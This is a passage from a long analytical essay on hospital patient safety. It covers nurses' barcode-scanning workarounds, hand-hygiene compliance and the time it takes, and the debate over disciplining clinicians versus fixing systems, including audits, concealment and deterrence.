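| Technology | 11 | Flat batteries; a computer trolley too big for the patient's room; similar beeps for right and wrong scans |
| Task | 3 | Scanning takes longer than other methods; someone has thrown away the packaging |
| Organisation | 12 | Missing wristbands; the pharmacy sends the wrong size of tablet; too few nurses |
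| Patient | 2 | The patient is asleep, agitated or under sterile drapes |
| Surroundings | 3 | The drug is in a distant refrigerator; no wireless signal; too much noise to hear the alarm |

Some barcodes would not scan because somebody had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode.

Nurses overrode 10.3% of the drug checks and 4.2% of the patient checks. About 60% of the patient overrides happened because the wristband was missing or unreadable. Koppel and colleagues concluded that no workaround was malicious and that repeating the rules or adding new ones might not reduce workarounds. They wanted hospitals to make the rules easier to follow than to evade and, where that was impossible, to coach staff instead of punishing them.

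The records are less informative about drugs. More than three quarters of the drug overrides were recorded under a general heading for scanning failures, which did not specify whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. Staff gave scanning being unnecessary as the reason for only four overrides that month. But a nurse who skipped scanning to save effort would be unlikely to admit it on a computer that had just recorded her name.

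Finding no malice also settles little, because hardly anyone thinks persistent violators want to hurt patients. The usual complaint is that they don't care enough about the rule, and a few of the 31 causes fit. Some nurses disliked the system, some thought getting drugs ready for scanning was the pharmacy's job, and some saw no safety benefit in scanning. The last group was wrong, since over one year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to switch to a different drug or patient instead of overriding the warning.

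Still, a conscientious nurse would run into most of the causes on the list as often as a careless one would. If a hospital disciplined nurses for every missed scan, it would mostly be punishing them for problems such as flat batteries and chewed wristbands.

### What nurses think of their own shortcuts

Newer equipment has not ended the problem. Disguised observers collected data in four Dutch hospitals from 2014 to 2016 for *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, by van der Veen and colleagues. The observers saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 drug administrations, according to the review *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*. Grailey, Hussain and colleagues note in *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* (2023) that scanning rates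 are still low in many hospitals. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* lists obstacles that the nurses in the 2008 study would have recognized, such as drugs without a working barcode, poor network connections and constant distractions.

*I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) examines how nurses feel about bending the rules. The researchers observed all or part of 91 shifts on six wards of two Australian hospitals, where nurses were supposed to take a computer trolley to the bedside and check each drug there. Many nurses were embarrassed to discuss their workarounds and called them "naughty" or "dodgy", but others saw them as the mark of an expert.

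Some of these workarounds were meant to protect patients. When a patient carried a resistant infection, nurses left the trolley at the door to avoid spreading germs to the next room. With no record at the bedside to check the drug against, they memorised the details, wrote the drug names on paper, or had a colleague read the details out from the doorway. A nurse in that position has to break either the infection-control rule or the rule about checking drugs against the record at the bedside.

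In one of the hospitals, the design of the computer system itself encouraged a violation. A warning appeared next to the name of any patient whose medicine was overdue, and everyone on the ward could see which nurse was responsible. Nurses felt that the warning made them look lazy or unable to cope, and some got rid of it by entering the medicine as delayed. At the other hospital, where a team shared the work and the warning appeared only when someone opened the patient's record, nurses treated it as a reminder.

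The wards also differed in whether they tolerated workarounds. Nurses who moved between wards told Debono and colleagues that they followed the local custom. A few wards did not accept workarounds, and staff from elsewhere said that nurses on one of them often worked through their breaks and went home late. So nurses there could follow the rules, but partly by using their own time. A manager who looked only at the compliance figures would miss this and conclude that the rules were easy to follow.

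### Why staff do not clean their hands

Hand hygiene needs much less equipment, so working conditions might seem a weaker excuse for neglecting it. Health Research & Educational Trust's *Hand Hygiene Project* (2010) describes how eight American hospitals, working with the Joint Commission, tried to find out why staff did not clean their hands. Most of the hospitals had believed their compliance was between 70 and 90%, but secret observers found that it was below 50%.

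The hospitals then sent coaches to ask staff why they had just failed to clean their hands. Ten causes turned up at all eight hospitals. Dispensers were in the wrong places. Staff had their hands full, forgot, or were distracted. Gloves got in the way, and some staff thought gloves made cleaning unnecessary. The remaining causes were poor training, poor data, a culture that did not stress hand hygiene, and a lack of accountability.

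Some of the remedies were simple. At one Texas hospital, catering staff had been putting on gloves, delivering 36 trays and washing their hands at the end. The hospital had them park the cart near a group of six rooms and clean their hands on leaving each room, which also counted as cleaning them before entering the next. It also stopped sending respiratory therapists between patients and the laboratory with blood samples. One therapist now draws the blood while another runs the tests, so each needs to clean their hands less often, and the hospital did not need more staff.

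By August 2010 all eight hospitals reported compliance of about 82%, up from below 50%. They measured only whether staff cleaned their hands on entering and leaving a patient's area, which is an easier standard than WHO's five moments, and they had no comparison group. But the rise is large, and it shows that a hospital with low compliance should not assume its staff are refusing to comply.

It is harder to say how much of the rise came from better working conditions. At least two of the hospitals also adopted policies that disciplined people more severely as their breaches added up. At Johns Hopkins, another of the eight, the head of neurosurgery reprimanded a young doctor who was a chronic offender, and a nursing manager called individual accountability "probably the most powerful thing that happened here". This fits poorly with Pronovost's later statement that Johns Hopkins had held nobody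 accountable.

Even the people who ran the project disagreed about what they had learned. Beth Lanham, who directed the work at a Wisconsin hospital, thought poor compliance was "not about individual people who don't care". William Parks, the chief medical officer in Texas, thought that nothing would happen without a policy that had "some teeth in it" and that doctors might be the hardest group to persuade.

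One employee in Colorado, who was rude to the infection control staff and did not clean his hands, seemed at first to support Parks's view. In half an hour with him, they learned that he believed his gloves protected patients and that he organised his work badly. They helped him rearrange it, and his attitude changed completely. A disciplinary panel that saw only his record and manner could easily have taken him for a persistent violator.

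### How many minutes it takes

Staff often say they are too busy to clean their hands every time. We can estimate the time they would need from published counts of opportunities, the moments that call for hand cleaning. In intensive care, *Liquid versus gel handrub formulation* recorded 15.7 opportunities per hour for nurses and 9.6 for physicians. *Hand hygiene compliance in the intensive care unit* found a lower figure for nurses, about 10 per hour. *Developing a design-based concept to improve hand hygiene* reports the highest figure of the three, up to 25 per hour in a neonatal unit.

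WHO allows 20 to 30 seconds for a hand rub, while an epidemiologist in the eight-hospital project assumed 15 seconds for a wash. The table shows how much time hand cleaning would take over an eight-hour shift at each of these durations.

| Staff | Opportunities per shift | Minutes at 15 seconds each | Minutes at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care physicians | 77 | 19 | 38 |
| Intensive care nurses, lower count | 80 | 20 | 40 |
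| Intensive care nurses, higher count | 126 | 31 | 63 |
| Neonatal intensive care staff | 200 | 50 | 100 |

An intensive care nurse would therefore spend between 20 minutes and an hour of her shift on full compliance. Some published estimates are higher than their own assumptions support. The epidemiologist who assumed 15 seconds per wash estimated more than two hours per shift, which would require more than 480 washes. Another doctor in the project put the number for nurses at 200 a day, which would take 50 minutes. *Hand hygiene compliance in the intensive care unit* gives an estimate of 17% of working time, or 82 minutes in eight hours. With one opportunity every six minutes, that is about a minute per cleaning, twice WHO's upper figure for a hand rub.

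Even the lower estimates are a lot to ask of a nurse who already has too little time. But she already spends some of that time. If she has 126 opportunities in a shift and takes half of them, at 30 seconds each, she spends 31 minutes. Reaching 70% would take about 13 minutes more, and going from there to 100% another 19. That extra time is a further reason for a hospital to set its disciplinary threshold well below 100%.

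The averages also don't show how busy some periods are. Relias Media's *Hand Hygiene in Hospitals* describes a study in which nearly half of the opportunities for hand hygiene occurred at a rate of 21 to 40 an hour. If each had required a one-minute trip to the sink, a nurse would have spent between a third and two thirds of the hour washing their hands. Alcohol rub at the bedside has cut this time a great deal, but 40 rubs of 30 seconds still take 20 minutes.

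A doctor on a ward round has a much weaker excuse. If he sees 20 patients in a row and cleans his hands before the first, between beds and after the last, he needs 21 hand rubs, which take about ten minutes in total. Some examinations would require more rubs, but he can do many of the rubs while walking or talking.

Managers can also reduce the number of times staff need to clean their hands. *Comparison of hand hygiene in single-room versus open-plan ICUs* reported 8.4 such occasions per observation session in a unit with single rooms and 11.9 in an open-plan one. Staff in the single rooms also cleaned their hands more often before touching a patient. In an open-plan unit, a nurse only has to turn around to reach the next bed, so it is easy to forget to clean their hands between patients.

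Staff clean their hands more often when they are being watched, which suggests that lack of time is not the whole explanation. In a German-style dispenser study summarised by Hartmann Science Center (2015), which belongs to a maker of hand disinfectants, staff cleaned their hands 21 times an hour while an observer was present and 8 times an hour during the rest of the shift. The observer may have come at busier times, and people can keep up an effort for two hours that they could not sustain for eight. But a gap that large is hard to explain if staff had no time to spare.

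The other is that staff clean their hands much more often after touching a patient than before, as Erasmus and colleagues found. Both take equally long, but cleaning afterwards also protects the clinician. Madden, Lydon and colleagues (2021), in *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance*, point out that earlier intensive care studies of this difference did not control for other influences. For example, staff may arrive at a bedside with their hands full. Self-protection probably still explains part of the difference, and better-placed dispensers will not make a doctor care as much about the patient's risk as about his own.

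### When half the staff break the rule

If half the doctors on a ward walk past the hand sanitizer dispenser without using it, the substitution test tends to excuse all of them, because a similar colleague might well have done the same. It does so even if the dispenser is full and within reach. Each violator therefore becomes less likely to be disciplined as the violation becomes more common, even if patients are dying from it.

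Defenders of the systems approach can reply that a widespread violation is strong evidence of a problem in the workplace. The doctors on a ward differ in age, character and training, so if most of them break the same rule, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the layout, the workload or the example set by senior staff. The wide gap between the best and worst units at Johns Hopkins also suggests a shared cause. Punishing a few doctors in the worst unit would be arbitrary and leave that cause in place.

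The best reply from the other side is that the substitution test is about what colleagues would have done, when the hospital needs to know what they could reasonably have done. Most drivers on a road may be speeding, but each of them can easily slow down. Reason's own decision tree partly reflects this, because it applies the test only to people who did not knowingly break a procedure. The difficulty mainly concerns people who skip hand cleaning out of habit, without deciding to, and schemes that apply the test to everyone.

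Each reply is right about a different stage. Before the hospital has done anything, a compliance rate of 50% is mostly a reason to look for shared causes. Once the hospital has filled the dispensers, shown everyone their figures and warned those with low rates, the relevant comparison for a clinician whose rate stays low is with colleagues who work under the same conditions and have had the same warning.

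Suppose all 20 doctors on a ward comply about half the time before the warning. If 17 of them are above 80% six months later and three have not changed, those three now fail the test of whether their colleagues would have done the same, which they would have passed before. The hospital should still check whether they have had sicker patients or worse shifts. If all 20 are still at 50%, the hospital has either missed the real cause or failed to convince anybody that the rule matters. Suspending three of them would then be unfair, and the head of the department would be more responsible than they are.

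This solution depends on the hospital warning everyone. If it warns only the doctors it already dislikes, it can't compare them with colleagues who got the same warning.

### Levitt and the incompetent minority

In 2014 a medical journal published a broader argument about whether individuals or systems cause harm. Philip Levitt, a retired neurosurgeon and former chief of staff at two Florida hospitals, had attacked the systems approach in the *Los Angeles Times*. Sidney Dekker, whose letter had criticised the 2009 article, and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to him.

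Dekker and Leveson, in *The systems approach to medicine*, denied that the approach excuses individuals from responsibility. In a well-designed system, they wrote, each person has specific responsibilities. A surgeon is responsible for operating safely, and others for giving him what he needs to do so. They described a New Zealand surgeon prosecuted over several patients' deaths. Medical students had been assisting him in operations because the hospital had nobody more competent available, and most surgeons in his place would have had similar trouble.

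They also pointed out that airlines keep checking their pilots' competence, rather than leaving it to each pilot's conscience, and have procedures for removing those who are not good enough. This is close to what supporters of accountability want from hospitals. But the New Zealand case does not help with the doctor who ignores a full dispenser, because he has everything he needs. Dekker and Leveson do not explain what the hospital should do with him.

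Levitt set out his evidence most fully in an article for *Skeptic* magazine, which Public Citizen reprinted in *Still Unsafe* (Levitt, 2014). The evidence has three main parts.

He begins with the Harvard Medical Practice Study, in which physicians reviewed more than 30,000 hospital charts from New York in the 1980s. By his reading, individual doctors were responsible for at least 61% of the harm, and faulty systems for only 6%. The 61% consists of technical mistakes during operations and other procedures, and failures to order the right test. These categories describe the errors but not their causes. If a tired surgeon with an untrained assistant cuts an artery, a reviewer will see a technical mistake, because charts rarely record how long the surgeon had been awake.

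A law firm's post, *Medical Errors and What We Don't Know About Them*, cites a Florida analysis that attributed only 4% of surgical complications to systems. The same doubt may apply to that analysis. In Levitt's specialty, *Medical errors in neurosurgery* (Rolston, Zygourakis and Han, 2014) found that only a quarter of errors were technical.

Levitt's second argument is that a few doctors cause most of the harm. About 2% of American doctors accounted for half of the money paid out for malpractice over roughly 20 years. He treats them as having caused half of the serious harm, but payouts depend on the specialty, the patient's lost earnings and the lawyers. Chance can also concentrate payouts on a few doctors. If 100 payouts fell at random on 1,000 equally careful doctors, about 45 doctors would account for half of the payouts. If the payouts differed in size, an even smaller group could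 account for half of the money.

The Australian figures he cites are more persuasive. Between 2000 and 2011, 3% of the country's doctors received 49% of nearly 19,000 formal complaints. If there were 70,000 doctors, the 3% with the most complaints would have received only about a quarter of them by chance alone. Some of the excess must reflect differences in specialty and in how difficult the patients were, but it would be surprising if none of it reflected the doctors themselves.

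Levitt combines the American figures to estimate that incompetent doctors kill 42,090 patients a year. He starts with 138,000 preventable deaths, counts 61% of them as the doctors' fault, and assigns half of those to the worst 2% of doctors. The estimate is less certain than its precision suggests, because it assumes that chart categories measure blame and that amounts of money can stand in for numbers of deaths.

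The third argument is that harm did not fall in the decade after hospitals adopted the systems approach. Shojania and Thomas's *Trends in adverse events over time* also cites a study of ten American hospitals, chosen for their safety efforts, that found no significant reduction. Levitt acknowledges an exception, Pronovost's work on infections from intravenous lines, which was saving an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 lives a year. That is a success for the systems approach, even if it was too small to show in the national total.

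Dekker and Leveson replied that checklists and standard procedures are only a small part of a systems approach. They compared judging the whole approach by them to trying a weak drug and declaring the disease untreatable. The point is fair, but it makes the approach hard to test, since its supporters can always say that a hospital that saw no improvement did not really adopt it. Levitt objected in a letter, *Challenging the systems approach*, that the approach and these techniques are inseparable in practice. Dekker and Leveson answered him again in *The bad apple theory won't work* (2014). In *Safety-III* (2026), Leveson still distinguishes her method from what health care does today.

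Levitt has probably shown that some doctors are much more dangerous than others, and that hospitals rarely remove them. But the dangerous doctors he describes are unskilled, and a surgeon can follow every safety rule and still operate badly. He wrote that checklists and time-outs "nibble around the edges" of the problem. He is an awkward ally for Wachter and Pronovost because he thinks little of one of the rules they most wanted to enforce. Hospitals need to test surgeons' competence, but suspending people for skipping time-outs would not do that.

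### Clinician, team or manager

If both individuals and conditions contribute to a violation, the hospital has to decide who should answer for it. *No Blame No Gain?* (Parker and Davies, 2020), by a doctor in Manchester and a philosopher in Oxford, offers a useful way to do this. They argue that the no-blame approach confuses blaming people with holding them responsible, and they want to replace it with a "responsibility culture".

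On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to avoid it. Both conditions come in degrees. A senior doctor knows more and has more power over the situation than a junior one, so he is more responsible for the same decision. Blame also requires a judgement that the act reveals a serious flaw in the person's character, motives or beliefs. Someone who faced real obstacles can therefore be responsible without deserving blame.

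Parker and Davies give the example of Dr Jackson, who is on his third day on a busy, understaffed ward. He prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it, without checking for allergies. He is responsible because he could have checked, as most doctors would have. But the pressure makes his mistake understandable, so Parker and Davies would have him reflect on it and perhaps retrain, with support and without punishment. They adapted this approach from the philosopher Hanna Pickard, who developed it for the care of people with addictions and personality disorders.

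They also raise a problem for anyone who rejects individual responsibility altogether. A no-blame hospital relies on staff to report their mistakes. If a clinician doesn't report one, the hospital can either blame the system again, which gives her no reason to report next time, or hold her responsible for not reporting. But if the hospital can hold her responsible for that, it is unclear why it can't also hold her responsible for some of her mistakes.

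The paper is about errors, but its argument applies quite well to violations. An intensive care nurse who misses a third of her hand cleanings on a hard shift is in much the same position as Dr Jackson, but the doctor on the ward round who has had two warnings is not, because the hospital has removed his excuses. Parker and Davies accept that blame would be appropriate if Dr Jackson had been under no pressure and had known about the allergy. Their argument therefore allows penalties in the cases Wachter and Pronovost had in mind, although it would exempt many of the people an audit would flag.

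They admit the distinction may disappear in everyday practice. A nurse whose manager orders her to take a course after a bad audit will probably feel punished, whatever the letter says. A hospital can make the difference more believable by giving everyone on the ward the same course, or by changing something about the ward at the same time.

The two conditions apply equally to the people around her. Colleagues often know about a violation, but a junior doctor who follows his consultant past the dispenser without cleaning his hands has little control over the custom of the ward, while the consultant has a great deal. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital in the Joint Commission project, a senior doctor said that if they caught a trainee not cleaning his hands on a round, they stopped and made everyone do it, which corrected the trainee without singling him out. A senior doctor who sets the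 opposite example should be held responsible for more than his own missed cleanings.

Managers often meet both conditions better than bedside staff do. Koppel and colleagues found that hospital committees routinely discussed the barcode workarounds, so the managers who ran the system must have known about them, and only they could buy new batteries or smaller trolleys. In the Australian hospitals, nurses believed that management expected them to break certain rules and "turned a blind eye" until something went wrong. One casual nurse said she sometimes had to hold the ward's keys, against hospital policy, and expected to be "hung out to dry" if there was an incident. Disciplining her for holding the keys would mean punishing her for doing what her managers wanted.

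Before a hospital suspends a clinician, it should require the unit's manager to show that the dispensers were full and to report how many patients the clinician was looking after and how well colleagues with a similar load had complied. Exempla Lutheran, the Colorado hospital in the Joint Commission project, followed roughly this order. It first set a schedule for checking and refilling every dispenser, and its infection prevention manager said that "we did not do accountability until we got that right".

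## Whether punishment drives violations out of sight

Even when a rule is sound and easy to follow, a penalty gives people who break it a reason to hide what they do. This was Dekker and Hugh's main objection in their January 2010 letter. If they are right, a hospital that starts suspending people may see its compliance figures improve while it learns less about what staff do.

Dekker and Hugh relied on a two-year study of "a large facility". They wrote that penalties there had not deterred undesirable behaviour and had led people to conceal it, which reduced accountability in the organisation. Intervention by peers had worked better than punishment by administrators. They also asked who would draw the line between blameworthy and blameless acts, and who would report the violations. A hospital can set up a fair panel to draw the line, but getting violations reported is harder because the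 people who see them are usually the violator's colleagues.

### The study behind the letter

Dekker and Tom Laursen, an air traffic controller, published the study as *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* in Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare in 2007. The organisation asked to remain anonymous. They do not name its industry, but nothing in their description suggests it was a hospital. It employed 1,400 people, including 400 operators who worked directly with a safety-critical process.

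Dekker and Laursen interviewed an organisation's staff before and after it switched to confidential incident reporting, and read its incident reports. For roughly the first six months, operators involved in an incident had to report it to their line manager, who usually responded with a reminder, coaching or retraining. Operators complied because other people would otherwise discover and report the incident, which could have harsher consequences. Under the confidential system, operators could report to a safety team of fellow operators, and nobody outside that team could connect them to the incident.

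After the switch, operators sent in more reports, and the reports were more detailed and relevant. Fear had not stopped operators from confessing errors and violations under the old system. They had confessed quickly to their managers because doing so ended the inquiry before anyone asked awkward questions. The organisation therefore received many confessions but learned very little from them. One operator admitted, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and said his manager had encouraged this by assuming the wrong cause.

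This study does not fully support the letter's claim. The main evidence that penalties did not deter is that the number of incidents had not fallen under the old system and different operators kept repeating the same ones. Many of those incidents were presumably unintentional errors, which a threat cannot deter. The penalties were also mostly mild. One trainee lost his job, but most people got the sort of coaching and retraining that Wachter and Pronovost wanted hospitals to try before any penalty.

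In the "peer intervention", operators interviewed colleagues after incidents and instructed them one to one, which is much easier than telling a surgeon to stop. There was no comparison group, and Dekker and Laursen had worked closely with the new safety team. They also concluded that operators reported more mainly because they felt they could make a difference, not because they no longer feared punishment. The letter omits this conclusion and attributes the improvement to less blame.

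Hand hygiene also differs from incident reporting in how hospitals get their information. They often depend on the people involved to report an incident, so they lose information if those people keep quiet. But staff don't report their own missed hand cleanings. Hospitals learn about those from observers or sensors, so penalties cannot reduce self-reporting.

The study is more relevant to what happens after an observer has recorded a missed hand cleaning. The coaches in the Joint Commission's eight-hospital project learned a lot by asking staff why they had just failed to clean their hands. If the answers could lead to a suspension, staff would have reason to give the one that best protected them. A nurse might say a full dispenser was empty, and a doctor who thinks the rule is pointless would be unwise to say so. The hospital would then find it harder to learn what to fix.

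### Punishing reports and punishing audited conduct

Dekker and Hugh wrote about penalties in general, but a hospital that punishes people for errors they report themselves affects honesty very differently from one that punishes conduct found by an independent audit.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, but the patient is unharmed and nobody else knows. If the hospital punishes reported errors, she risks a warning by reporting it and almost nothing by staying silent. This gives her a reason to hide the error, and her colleagues will see that they have the same reason to hide theirs.

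Dekker and Laursen noted that reporting to confidential systems dropped dramatically or stopped when something such as a court case threatened to expose contributors. NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation, which is independent of the regulator and the airlines, was receiving about 30,000 reports a year.

When an independent audit detects violations, clinicians gain nothing by staying silent about them. If an observer sees a doctor examine a patient without cleaning his hands, she records it whether or not he admits it. Punishing him does not make it riskier for a nurse to report a wrong dose. Punishing violations found by audit is the policy Wachter and Pronovost had in mind.

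Keeping safety reports separate from discipline is not always easy. Suppose a nurse reports that her team nearly operated on the wrong knee, and mentions that the surgeon had refused to hold a time-out. If managers suspend him because of her report, the next nurse may leave that detail out, but ignoring it leaves patients in danger. A reasonable compromise is to send an auditor to his next few operations and base any penalty on what she sees. He may well follow the rules while she is there, but that at least protects those patients.

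Laursen still presents punishment and learning as alternatives. His June 2026 slides, *How to set up a reporting system* (Laursen, 2026), list "Not getting caught next time" as a result of punishment and include the line "You can learn or you can blame". This is right about a single report, since people will not tell a hospital everything if it may punish them for what they report. But a hospital could learn from reports and punish violations found in its audits, provided staff believe it will keep the two separate.

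### Do staff expect fair treatment?

Many hospital staff would be slow to believe such a promise. In the 2025 staff survey of England's National Health Service, 86% said their organisation encouraged them to report errors, near misses and incidents, but only 59% said it treated the staff involved fairly (NHS, 2026). Patient Safety Learning (2026), a British charity, called this a "significant disconnect" between what organisations tell staff and how staff expect to be treated. Some of the other 41% presumably had no view either way. About half of the staff invited to take part responded.

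The survey also found that 71% of respondents would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, down from 75% in 2021. Only 60% felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them. The combined score for raising concerns was the lowest in five years.

Fear of punishment may not be the main reason for this decline, because the share of staff who expected fair treatment was slightly higher than in 2022. Over the last year, the share confident that their organisation would act if they spoke up fell from 49.5% to 47.6%. This fits Dekker and Laursen's finding that people report problems when they think it will make a difference.

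American staff gave similar answers about fairness. In a 2024 federal survey of 284,036 people at 445 hospitals, 64% said leaders treated staff fairly after mistakes and emphasised learning and support, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*.

Some Asian hospitals did much worse. *Patient Safety Culture* (2026), a study of Kien An Hospital in Hai Phong, Vietnam, found that only 29.0% of responses about non-punitive treatment of errors and 25.9% of those about open communication were positive. It urged hospitals to separate error reporting from administrative and financial penalties.

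A survey of 792 nurses in China, *The Relationship Between Barriers to Medical Error Disclosure and Patient Safety Culture* (2026), found that financial concerns were the greatest barrier to disclosing errors, ahead of psychological barriers and lack of knowledge. *Patient safety culture assessment in five public hospitals of Sichuan Province* (2025) links concealment to performance evaluations that count staff errors. This explanation is plausible, but a survey of attitudes cannot show how many errors staff hide.

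In *From blame to learning*, Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tried to change these attitudes by training all 70 head nurses at an 800-bed hospital in Cairo in the principles of just culture. They surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after the training, and found that the nurses kept silent less and reported errors more often and more accurately. The improvements averaged about one and a half standard deviations, which is surprisingly large given that the training was for the nurses' managers. There was no control group, and the results came from questionnaires, so some nurses may have given the answers they thought their managers wanted. Still, a just culture keeps sanctions for reckless behaviour, so the result gives some reason to think that a hospital can encourage openness without giving up all penalties.

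These studies are mostly about errors, and none of them tested penalties for conduct found by an audit. They support the usual case against punishing people for what they report. They also suggest that a hospital planning to penalise violations should first try to convince staff that their incident reports will stay out of disciplinary files.

A hospital can check whether penalties discourage staff from reporting near misses by comparing the number of reports before and after the penalties begin. If the number drops suddenly while the workload stays the same, staff are probably having about as many near misses as before but reporting fewer of them.

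### How to hide from an audit

People can still conceal violations from an independent audit, for example by protecting colleagues who commit them. In their reply to Dekker and Hugh, Wachter and Pronovost conceded that it was human nature to avoid "ratting out" colleagues, especially when penalties were at stake.

This matters most for time-outs. A nurse who will work with the same surgeon next week might tell her manager about a refusal if it will lead to a conversation. She may not report it if the surgeon will be barred from operating for two weeks.

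Penalties could also undermine reminders between colleagues. Staff at the North Carolina hospital observed one another, and they would have had good reason to record fewer misses if those observations had counted towards a suspension. A hospital should therefore not use reminders between colleagues as disciplinary evidence.

Clinicians can also escape an audit by following the rule only when somebody is watching, though they may not do this deliberately. In interviews for *Learning hand hygiene from the champions* (2024), health workers described observation on the ward as a helpful prompt, much like a poster or a reminder from a colleague. But someone who faces suspension has a stronger motive to look out for observers, and perhaps to warn friends when one arrives.

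Research on audits in other fields suggests that hospitals should make audit visits hard to predict. According to a Cato Institute research brief (2022), random audits work better than predictable ones when people can hide what they are doing. Auditing less often can also deter fraud better in the short term, possibly because people learn a little more about how the auditors work from each visit.

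The brief also warns against judging enforcement before people have had time to adapt to it. A hospital whose compliance jumps in the first month of a penalty policy should therefore wait before declaring success. It should also compare the observers' figures with a measure that staff cannot easily fake, such as how much hand rub they use on days without an observer.

Staff can also falsify records, as nurses in Ontario did even though they risked little more than a computer alert. If surgeons could be suspended because the time-out box was left blank, they would want it ticked too, and few nurses would want to argue with them. Any penalty for skipping a time-out should therefore be based on a recording or the account of someone who watched.

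### Cameras, computer triggers and secret observers

Wachter and Pronovost thought better auditing was the answer to concealment, and suggested video surveillance, computerised triggers, and "unannounced, secret monitoring" by hospital staff. They accepted that hospitals must preserve the openness between colleagues on which learning depends, but did not explain how to do this while secretly watching staff. They also thought that expecting more of the same methods to produce the safety patients deserve "borders on magical thinking".

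Video is best suited to the time-out, which happens in one room at a known moment. A recording shows whether the team stopped, so a junior nurse does not have to testify against a surgeon. It can also clear a surgeon who has been wrongly accused. But the camera may film a patient who is unconscious and partly undressed. Patients would need to consent, and the hospital would have to delete the recordings quickly and limit who can watch them.

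Cameras are harder to justify at the bedside, where they would film patients and visitors for hours to catch lapses that last a few seconds. Pointing the camera at the dispenser would protect privacy better, but it would not show whether the doctor then touched something else before reaching the patient.

Wachter and Pronovost did not define computerised triggers, but presumably they meant software that flags suspicious records for a person to review. Such software intrudes less than a camera, because the hospital already holds the records. It could catch a checklist that somebody completed before the patient was asleep, but it would miss one that a nurse ticked at the right time for a check that never happened.

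Secret observers solve the problem of people behaving better when they know they are being watched, but they probably damage trust the most. Flynn and Brennan (2021), in *Grounded accountability in life-and-death high-consequence healthcare settings*, cite earlier research suggesting that surveillance and audit can weaken employees' loyalty and damage trust. They distinguish imposed accountability, which relies on formal checks and numbers, from felt accountability, in which people willingly answer for their work. A doctor who cleans his hands because he cares about his patients may resent being treated as a suspect.

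Flynn and Brennan's own interviews suggest that staff can accept some firmness. They spoke to 41 clinicians, managers and board members at two Irish hospitals about serious incidents, and 35 described a just culture that does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. However, each hospital's chief executive had nominated the person who helped choose the interviewees, so the sample may have left out unhappy staff. Staff who accept that wilful violations deserve punishment may also still object to a colleague secretly taking notes.

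Secret monitoring also seems to conflict with Wachter and Pronovost's own condition that audits be fair and transparent. A hospital can partly reconcile the two by announcing the rules of the audit but not the dates of the visits. Its observers can work openly once they arrive. It could still use secret observers to estimate a whole ward's compliance, as long as they record no names.

### The chance of being caught and the size of the penalty

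Deterrence means discouraging conduct by threatening a penalty. In the simplest model, what matters is the expected penalty:

Expected penalty = chance of being penalised × size of the penalty

Imagine a doctor who misses 20 hand cleanings a day, or 4,000 over a year of 200 working days. A week's suspension would cost him $5,000. The hospital could instead impose a consequence he would pay $25 to avoid, such as an awkward talk with his department head.

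| | Rare suspension | Frequent small consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the doctor each time | $5,000 | $25 |
| Chance for each missed cleaning | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected cost of each missed cleaning | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Average time between penalties | Five years | Five working days |

Most people probably would not find the two policies equally daunting, though a perfectly calculating doctor who cared only about the average penalty would. Under the policy of rare suspensions, a doctor can expect to miss about 20,000 cleanings before he is suspended, and by then he will have learned to expect no punishment. Under the other policy, he faces a small consequence about once a week.

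Research on crime generally supports frequent penalties. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the evidence and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. NSI (2024), a research company, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, which researchers have studied much less. But speed probably matters for hand cleaning, because a doctor will hardly remember one missed cleaning a month later.

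The severity of punishment still has some effect. Nagin describes an experiment in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. Being caught therefore has to have an unpleasant consequence, though it "need not be draconian".

Making long sentences longer achieved much less. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. The law reduced arrests among them by about 20%. Extra prison time for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on an earlier essay by Nagin, states that short sentences may deter but that lengthening long ones adds very little. If doctors respond similarly, introducing a brief suspension where there was no penalty could matter a good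 deal, but extending it from two weeks to two months would matter much less.

Speeding is a closer comparison to doctors skipping hand hygiene than armed robbery is, because it is also common, quick and usually harmless on any one occasion. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used speed camera records covering more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of reoffending by 70%. Higher fines had only a small additional effect. But a hospital would find it hard to detect violations as reliably, because speed cameras work all day, while staff may protect their colleagues.

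Nagin also suggests why being caught may matter more than the sentence. Someone who is arrested can lose the respect of family and friends, whatever the court decides later. A doctor might mind his colleagues' disapproval more than the loss of a week's pay. Being caught would deter him in this way only if they disapproved, and they probably would not on a ward where half of them skip hand cleaning too.

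A harsher penalty can backfire if it makes colleagues less willing to report. Suppose operating-room staff report half of a surgeon's refusals to hold a time-out, and each report leads to a one-week suspension. The expected penalty for each refusal is half a week. If the hospital raises the suspension to four weeks, and staff find this so excessive that they report only one refusal in ten, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 weeks. The hospital also hears about only a fifth as many refusals as before.

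Imposing small, frequent consequences for missed hand cleaning requires a lot of observation, though perhaps less than one might think. If the doctor in the table cleans his hands half the time, an observer has to watch 80 of his 8,000 opportunities a year to catch 1% of his misses. For 200 such doctors, that is 16,000 observations. An observer who sees ten opportunities in each 20-minute visit would need about 530 hours a year, less than a third of a full-time job. In practice she would need longer, because she has to walk between wards and doctors clean their hands more often when she is watching.

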